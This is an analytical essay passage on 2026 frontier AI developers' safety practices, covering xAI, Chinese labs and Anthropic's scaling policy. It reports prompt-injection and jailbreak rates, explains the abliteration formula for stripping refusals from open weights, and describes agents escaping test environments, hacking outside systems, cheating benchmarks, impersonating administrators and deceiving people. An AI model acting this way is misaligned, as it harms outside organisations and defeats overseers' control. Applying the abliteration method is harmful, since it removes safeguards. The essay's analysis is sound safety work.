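xAI now publishes much more than it did when Grok 4 came out. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November both describe safety testing before release. For Grok 4.20, in spring 2026, the company gave outside evaluators an early version so that they could test its refusals and look for deception. It also ran an automated audit in which one AI system invents situations that might tempt another to misbehave.

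In xAI's published tests, Grok 4.20 did worse than Grok 4 on some safety measures. As an agent, it carried out 30% of openly malicious tasks, up from 14%. Attacks that hid instructions in the material the model was reading succeeded 33% of the time, up from 2%. Extra safety instructions may have improved Grok 4's figures, so the real decline could be smaller. xAI still concluded that, with safeguards, the new model posed no significantly greater risk than its predecessors. Because xAI published the figures, others can dispute that conclusion.

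xAI's reasoning about cyberattack is also relevant to the wider objection. The company argued that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase the risk because it was no better at hacking than the best existing models. This is the objection's fifth premise, used by a follower to justify its own release. It works only if attackers can already get as much help from the stronger models, and those models may have better safeguards.

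By August, the safeguards had improved. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested whether models could spot dangerous requests disguised as ordinary research while still doing legitimate work. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the disguised requests and completed 64.8% of the routine tasks. No other model LatchBio tested got above 50% on both. That is a real achievement given xAI's history, although about four in ten of the disguised requests still got through. LatchBio also found that this version did much better than the earlier versions of Grok 4.6 it had tested, which suggests that the first customers used a version with weaker safeguards.

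SpaceX also reported record scores for Grok 4.7 on LatchBio's test and on HackerBench, which measures how well a model blocks malicious hacking requests. LatchBio's test is the better evidence, because SpaceX developed HackerBench.

xAI has defended its general approach in several ways. Its frameworks describe loss-of-control scenarios as speculative and hard to specify, which is true of the details, though other developers give the same uncertainty as a reason to prepare. In 2025 the company also argued that running Grok in public on X helps it find and fix problems quickly. That works for offensive posts, which millions of people can see, but not for someone who asks about a pathogen in a private conversation.

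xAI regards refusing legitimate biology research as equally harmful to helping an attacker. Refusals can slow down doctors and people who track outbreaks. But researchers who are refused can usually find another tool, while one successful biological attack could do enormous damage, so the two harms are comparable only if successful misuse is extremely unlikely.

### How close a careless developer came

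xAI is strong evidence against the idea that wealth or a worried founder makes a developer careful. It had both before Grok 4, and the company still tested less openly, promised less and protected its model later than its main rivals did. Musk's support for stricter AI regulation did not become a strict policy at his own company.

This case also shows how easily the record of who has led could have been different. If Grok 4 had scored one point higher, the world's most capable public model for four weeks would have been one with no published safety results. OpenAI released GPT-5 at the end of those weeks and must already have had a version of it, so xAI would probably not have had the strongest model if unreleased ones are included. But that would not have protected anyone from misuse of Grok 4, which was available to the public.

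There is little reason to think carelessness caused xAI to fall behind afterwards. Musk attributed part of Grok 4.8's delay to a rewrite of the company's training software, and the loss of so many founders can't have helped. Weak safeguards didn't visibly speed xAI up either. Its rivals pulled away in 2026 as it expanded its testing, but apparently for other reasons. We can't separate these effects by looking at one company.

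xAI's improvement does fit the idea that developers become more careful as they gain customers and attract regulators. If so, the care came after the company had already released a model with expert-level biology knowledge. xAI also still has one of the largest supplies of computing power in the industry. One strong release could bring it back to the front, as happened with Google DeepMind in October, and its current framework would let xAI decide for itself whether that model was safe enough.

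## Safety practice at Chinese frontier developers

xAI has at least published rules on catastrophic risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, the Chinese developers closest to the frontier, have published much less, and outside testers have found some of their models more willing than American ones to help with cyberattacks or sensitive biology. All four release model weights, so users can remove many of the protections the models do have. In August 2026, however, Z.ai held back a model's weights for two weeks because of its hacking skills, and in October Moonshot removed hacking material from a new model's training data.

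### What Chinese law requires

China has detailed rules about what a chatbot may say. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, apply to any company offering generative AI to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must assess its security and file it with the authorities. A technical standard from February 2024 explains how to do the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a large sample of them must be acceptable. The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second.

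The list of risks starts with threats to state power and social stability, and also covers discrimination, business misconduct and violations of personal rights. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford notes that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse of AI for hacking or biology.

In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking censored its Chinese answers about as much as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The Kimi model was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. American models answered 8% under the same conditions. The censorship and jailbreak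 tests are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that DeepSeek worked harder on censoring the topics its government cares about most than on refusing malicious requests.

The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to someone abroad who downloads a Chinese model, or to a model that a company develops and uses internally.

Newer Chinese documents deal more directly with mass harm. In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns about weapons knowledge, loss of human control and misuse of open models, but is only guidance and has no penalties. In October 2026, the government proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting exports of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities (AsiaOne, *Moonshot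 curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). But the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026), so it may do little about open-weight models.

### Voluntary commitments and frameworks

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was among the companies that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared developers' frameworks with the European Union's code of practice. It listed a framework for each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. According to The Next Web, Z.ai still published no framework for GLM-5.2, which it released in June 2026.

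In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed the safety commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade body. They promised to set up safety teams, try to misuse their own models before attackers do, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. The commitments don't cover which risks a company would find intolerable or when it would stop work, so outsiders have little to check.

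Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy focused on AI safety, published the most detailed Chinese safety framework in July 2025. Neither organisation competes at the frontier. The framework considers where a developer will deploy a model, who might cause harm with it and which capability would let them. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines mark realistic routes towards them. A developer can release a model normally and monitor it if it stays below the yellow lines. If a model crosses a yellow line, the developer must strengthen protections and control deployment. If it crosses a red line, the developer must suspend work or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

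In the laboratory's first round of tests in 2025, no model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattack. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the February update, added a harder test of whether a model can copy itself when computing resources are scarce, and proposed countermeasures for the dangers it examined. This is serious work on the same risks that worry American developers. But it came out before Chinese models became much better at hacking that summer, and no developer has to follow it.

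### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and published detailed safety results eight months later, in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with the company's "risk control system". This system checks each user's question against a list of risky keywords and sends any matches to another DeepSeek model, which determines whether to withdraw the answer.

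People who download R1 don't get that system. DeepSeek acknowledged this in the same paper, warning that further training could undo the model's protections and advising companies that host R1 to add similar controls. Millions of people had already downloaded the model by the time the paper came out.

DeepSeek's models were also easy to turn against their users. NIST found that agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they read, an attack known as agent hijacking. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST was hardly a neutral observer, since it announced the results with a boast from the US commerce secretary that American AI dominates, but a twelvefold difference is hard to attribute to presentation.

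UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes the British government's evaluations of more recent open-weight models as largely unimpeded by safeguards, with only occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had made a very basic mistake: anyone on the internet could open a database containing its users' chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek responded well, closing the database soon after Wiz got in touch.

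Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but in 2025 it offered Qwen3-Max only through its own services. It also released Qwen3Guard, a set of open-weight filters that classify prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. Other companies can use these filters with their own models, although an attacker running a model on their own computer would leave them out.

There is less independent evidence about Alibaba's models than about DeepSeek's or Z.ai's. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL had uneven results in the tests by Ma and colleagues, but so did Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

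### Tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's safeguards uneven.

CAISI first gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an obviously malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. Jailbreaks didn't help much, and even the most effective of 30 public ones tended to make its answers less detailed. When CAISI then gave it ten of ExploitBench's browser-attack tasks without stating a criminal purpose, it never refused.

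In biology, the model answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the results measure how readily the model answered but not how useful its answers would be.

GLM-5.2 did best against hijacking, with none of 31 public attacks working on it. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models, though fewer than closed American ones.

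The comparison of safeguards is somewhat unfair to Z.ai as a service provider. CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers provide to the public, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with only the protections trained into the model. Customers of Z.ai's own service may encounter more safeguards, though CAISI's setup is realistic for someone who downloads the weights.

Results from the non-profit SaferAI look worse for Z.ai. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Dual-use tasks have both harmful and legitimate purposes, which probably explains much of the difference from CAISI's first test. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse openly criminal requests but help with ones that could be innocent.

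According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, hackers on Russian-language forums found they could get GLM-5.2's help just by telling it they wanted to protect their company from brute-force attacks, which guess passwords by trying huge numbers of them.

### Passive compliance or a different system of care

Critics could argue that Chinese developers meet the state's demands about content and do little else. The missing frameworks and the eight-month wait for R1's safety results support this view. Z.ai published no test results of its own for GLM-5.2's safeguards, hacking skills or resistance to hijacking.

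A more favourable view is that China handles AI safety through a different system. Chinese companies must test their public services to a legal standard and answer to a regulator that can stop them. Much of this happens in private, so Western ratings based on public documents undercount it.

GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking partly supports the favourable view. Z.ai had published nothing about this resistance, so a rater who relied on documents would have missed a strength. But the cyberattack and biology results come from direct tests, so a different style of documentation can't explain them.

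The companies seem to take care where someone demands it. The government demands control of political content, and business customers want agents that strangers can't hijack. Nobody with much power over Z.ai has yet demanded that it stop a foreign user from developing a cyberattack. American disclosure laws would be unlikely to add that pressure, because the main duties in California and New York apply only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and says it has doubled every year since 2022. Another doubling would still leave it at less than half the threshold.

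### Why open weights weaken safeguards

UK AISI explains that monitoring, filters and account bans all depend on controlling access to a model. A developer that publishes the weights therefore can't apply these safeguards to every user.

Refusal training is part of the model and does survive the download. But it consists of changes to the same parameters that the user now has, and the user can change them again. One way is to train the model further on examples of harmful requests with helpful answers. Another, known as abliteration, needs no further training. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues recorded the internal activity of language models as they read harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gave a direction, r, that was closely linked to refusal. They then changed each matrix of parameters W that adds to this internal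 activity:

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1. The new matrix W′ can no longer push the model's activity in the direction of refusal, so the model answers most harmful requests and otherwise works much as before. The method worked on all 13 models tested. The largest had 72 billion parameters. Z.ai's latest models have about ten times as many and may take more effort to modify, but CAISI still treats its GLM-5.2 results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

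| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and account bans | Cover every user | Don't reach people who run the model themselves |
| Filters on questions and answers | Cover every user | Work only if whoever runs the model adds them |
| Refusal training | Works unless users find a jailbreak | Users can remove it |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Limits what the model can do | Lasts until someone trains the skill back in |
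| Withdrawing a dangerous model | Possible | Impossible, because copies remain |

Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that the testing organisation Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can fix these flaws for all users at once, while people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep the faulty version.

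The size of Z.ai's latest large model offers a little protection against misuse. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the minimum memory for running it at 217 GB, far more than an ordinary computer has, but an organised criminal group could rent the hardware.

Defenders of open weights say that releasing them also helps to protect people. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, suffered a breach involving OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. Safeguards on leading American models prevented it from using them to investigate, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Moonshot makes a similar argument about older software that gets little attention from security experts. Open weights also let outsiders test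 a model without the developer's cooperation, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers Delangue's argument overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case does show that refusals can harm defenders. But a closed developer could solve that problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version without giving it to attackers.

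### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights. It had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities, and GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly above the best American models. The model also became better at exploiting flaws, by more than Z.ai had planned. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the model picked up the extra skill by pursuing whatever its training rewarded.

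During the delay, selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the training changes the model itself. Z.ai admitted that once the weights were public, it couldn't control how people changed or used them.

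Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28. The licence requires a security review only for organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). Very few companies are that large, and they are among the least likely to use the model for crime.

Later tests suggest that the two weeks achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But the security company Irregular also found little resistance when it tested the released weights. *Open-weight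 AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once, the best result the company had seen from an open-weight model.

In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Closed models also rely on memorised code, but a model that ignores a direct instruction should worry an operator who wants to limit what an agent does.

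A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for holding back weights. It was a change for Z.ai, which had released GLM-5.2 with open weights from the start. The length of the delay was less unusual. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it planned to publish the weights 11 days later, and mentions no safety reason. Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still holding back the main one.

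OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models to registered organisations, with no fixed end date. Z.ai's restrictions ended after two weeks, when most of the world's software was no better defended than before. The delay is evidence that Z.ai now takes the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that it has found a way to release such a model safely.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

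In October, Moonshot tried a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyber-related material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but keeping general programming. It had some reason to worry. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Kimi K3 had escaped from a restricted test environment in August and gone online to find a benchmark's answers.

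This approach is more promising for open weights because users can't restore a missing skill just by switching off refusals. They would have to teach it to the model, which takes data and expertise.

On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar model without the precautions and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. The precautions therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Programming and hacking overlap so much that a developer probably can't remove much more hacking ability without making the model worse at programming.

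Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that rule, it could still publish a model almost as good at hacking as the best closed ones, whose developers restrict who can use them and for what. Moonshot also can't control what its competitors publish. It reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who found Kimi K3.1 Pro too limited could download DeepSeek's model instead.

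## How careful the leading developers are in absolute terms

The leading developers test and protect their models better than most rivals do, but none has shown that the remaining risk is acceptably small. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, the highest grade for plans to control very capable AI was a D+. Four of the leading developers have weakened promises to pause, and in 2026 AI agents at two of them got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

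### Two standards for "careful enough"

By one standard, a developer is careful enough if it follows its own published rules. Outsiders can partly check this, but the developer can rewrite the rules, and it can follow them and still leave people unprotected. Anthropic's policy requires it to keep its precautions in line with its latest public description of them or to report important deviations. In August 2026, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic followed the policy by reporting the gap, even though part of the protection had been missing all that time.

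A stricter standard requires the chance of disaster to be below a stated level. This is the standard that matters to everyone outside the company, but developers rarely state a level that anyone could check. In the same August document, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". "Low" could mean a 1% chance of catastrophe in each six-month period, or a 0.1% chance. At 1%, the risk over five years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, for one developer and 26% for three developers with the same independent risk. At 0.1%, the figures are about 1% and 3%.

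A number would help only if someone could measure the risk. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers publish results on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Biological risk is also hard to measure. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with people take so long that stronger models are available before the results come in.

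### How the promises to pause changed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause, and some Anthropic employees had described it the same way to outsiders. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

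| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If protections aren't ready | Don't train or deploy the model | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Standard for Anthropic's own models | Risk below "acceptable levels", whatever others do | A list of planned protections |
| Standard for the whole industry | None | A "strong argument" for safety, which Anthropic recommends but does not promise to meet alone |
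| Future improvements | Required safeguards at each safety level | Public goals, not firm commitments |
| Regular risk reports | Not required | Every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

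- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

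Neither situation is likely to arise often. OpenAI roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 about a week after its release, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody is close behind. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and Anthropic has now made that part of its policy. The other promise requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so a single careless one is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

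The new policy is stronger in other ways. It requires risk reports to cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any decision to go ahead that the company justifies largely by the risks other developers create anyway. But the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. In the critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company has replaced firm barriers with arguments that only the company itself has to find reasonable.

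The other three companies' promises have also weakened. In December 2025, METR still listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the eight developers whose frameworks set conditions for halting development. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that all three, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four had made their pledges depend on competitors.

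OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Once a model reaches "Critical", the framework requires safeguards even during development, but OpenAI decides whether they have reduced the risk enough. It made that judgment about GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cyberattack and then released. The institute also objects that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group.

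Google DeepMind's framework has said since early 2025 that the company's use of its protections may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. According to the institute, it is unclear who at the company could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's rules changed less than their new labels suggest.

### The weakest-link argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change was the weakest-link argument. In the invented case with a leader at 1% and three laggards at 10% each, a pause by the leader cuts the total risk only from 27.8% to 27.1%. Without a careful company to set an example, publish safety research and press for regulation, the laggards might become more reckless. If each laggard's risk rose from 10% to just over 10.3%, the pause would increase the total risk.

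The result changes if the leader is as dangerous as the rest. With all four developers at 10%, the total risk is 34.4%, and a pause by one lowers it to 27.1%. The pause would increase the total only if the risk from each of the other three rose above 13.1%. The case for carrying on is therefore strong when the leader's own risk is already tiny and much weaker otherwise. Anthropic's argument assumes something close to the third premise, so the argument can't also be evidence for that premise.

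The argument also fits badly with the objection. If the least careful developer rarely mattered, a careful company could reasonably stop for a while. Under Anthropic's policy, stopping is reasonable only when nobody is close behind or every close rival is careful too. A defender of the objection could answer that this is why careful companies must stay in front, but that would mean the careless ones are close enough to affect how much care the leader takes.

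Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the new policy: its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, American politics had turned against regulation, and no company could provide the highest levels of protection by itself. To illustrate the last point, it cited a judgment by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected that option as contrary to the policy's purpose. Rejecting it was honest, and a promise that a company can't keep protects nobody. But the developer with the best safety rating has still given up promising to keep its own risk acceptable. Anthropic warns in the policy that "we cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced", referring to AI that can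 automate top-level research.

In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers applied only if several well-funded companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms, and no company offered to go first.

However, the companies have more freedom to slow down than this suggests. Cotra notes that by September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety, without waiting for an international agreement. Fear of losing the lead is a stronger reason to refuse a year-long pause than to refuse a delay of a few weeks.

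### METR's review of Anthropic's risk

METR has published the most useful outside judgment of a leading developer's absolute risk. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

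The reason for the low risk matters as much as the rating. In simplified form, the chance of catastrophe from a misaligned model is a product of three probabilities:

risk = P(the model is misaligned) × P(it can do catastrophic harm unnoticed) × P(safeguards fail)

Each of the last two probabilities assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose the three are 10%, 1% and 50%, where the 1% is the chance that the model is able to do such harm. The risk is 0.05%, and almost all of the safety comes from the model's limited ability. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 2.5%, even though the developer is just as careful.

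Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is built in a similar way. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Anthropic is less confident about its final safeguards, which it thinks are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also says that it may have underestimated its models' hidden capabilities, and that these could jump suddenly in larger models. Since July, Anthropic has released two stronger versions of Fable, so METR's agreement that the risk was low may no longer hold for the models in use in December.

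METR called its October review relatively lightweight. It worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic removed nothing and METR's conclusions did not change. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI might dangerously speed up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

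That is a problem even by the first standard, because a rule triggered by a threshold protects people only if the company notices when a model crosses that threshold. Anthropic had also revised the threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report.

### Agents that reached other organisations' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own test records and announced on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September.

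All four Anthropic cases happened during tests of cyberattack skills. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake connected them to the real internet. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions.

Anthropic missed the fourth case in its first search of about 141,000 records and found it in August, while gathering material for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into someone else's system in January, and Anthropic released the model in February without knowing this. After finding the case, the company searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Such failures are evidently rare, but leading developers run so many tests that some still happen.

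People disagree about what the incidents show. Anthropic told the US Congress in a letter that they were best understood as the result of the configuration mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later retreated from that letter. Either explanation counts against the third premise, because misaligned goals would mean that alignment training had failed, and a configuration mistake would mean that the company had failed at a basic precaution and not found out for months.

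*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages about their tasks, sometimes while impersonating an administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. In a UK AI Security Institute test involving Claude Mythos 5, agents invented human identities to deceive people.

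The incidents are poor evidence that the leading developers are worse than their rivals. Moonshot trails the leaders, and its Kimi K3 model also escaped a restricted test environment in August. Rivals may also have disclosed fewer incidents because a developer that never searches its records will have none to disclose.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The law exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the law covers incidents during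 testing. If it doesn't, European rules will barely apply to a model in the months before its release, when only the developer has it.

METR's president testified to a U.S. Senate subcommittee on September 30 about the Hugging Face incident and similar risks across the industry (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The U.S. government had already intervened over a different danger. Anthropic had judged Claude Fable 5's safeguards good enough for the public, but within days of the model's public release in June, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute.

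### What the leaders do that others don't

Much of this evidence exists only because the leading developers published it or let outsiders look. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment, early in 2026, of the risk that AI agents inside AI companies could act against those companies. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

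The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

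Anthropic also publishes its own mistakes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several from the August document. In one, unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. In another, Anthropic's training graded the models partly on their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is really doing. These mistakes count against Anthropic in absolute terms, although admitting them compares well with its rivals, since few companies would do so.

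Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered critics in October by listing costly precautions the company had taken, including delaying Mythos and using unusually strict biology filters. He said the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. If so, the safeguards may have prevented harm that a less protected model would have allowed. He also acknowledged that the company had made some mistakes, and defended the looser policy as necessary for flexibility.

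### Why arriving first doesn't make the first arrival safe

The leading developers are most clearly ahead in preventing misuse by customers. But filters, account bans and trained refusals offer much less protection against a model that escapes its developer's control before release. Anthropic's four incidents all involved models running without the cyber safeguards used in their public versions.

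Being first may even be a disadvantage when it comes to the risk of losing control of a model. If that risk is low mainly because models can't yet do enough harm, the developer with the most capable model loses this protection first. A developer half a year behind keeps it for half a year longer, even if it is careless. The leader has to replace the protection with better alignment and monitoring before anyone else needs to, and METR was not convinced that Anthropic had done so.

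If the leading developer's AI poses a 5% risk, the total risk from AI is at least 5%, even if no other developer catches up. A head start can give the world time to prepare for later models, but it gives no warning about the first one.

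## Whether a focus on safety costs a developer its place at the frontier

Care takes time, money and staff that rivals can spend on better models. The objection's fourth premise is that a careful developer does not lose the lead because of this. Anthropic is the best evidence for the premise, with the highest safety rating, the capability record in June 2026 and revenue of $17 billion in the following quarter. But most of the precautions Anthropic kept took few resources for a company of its size. It dropped the promise that could have set it back most, and its chief executive now wants laws that would slow its rivals too.

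### How care costs a developer and how it helps

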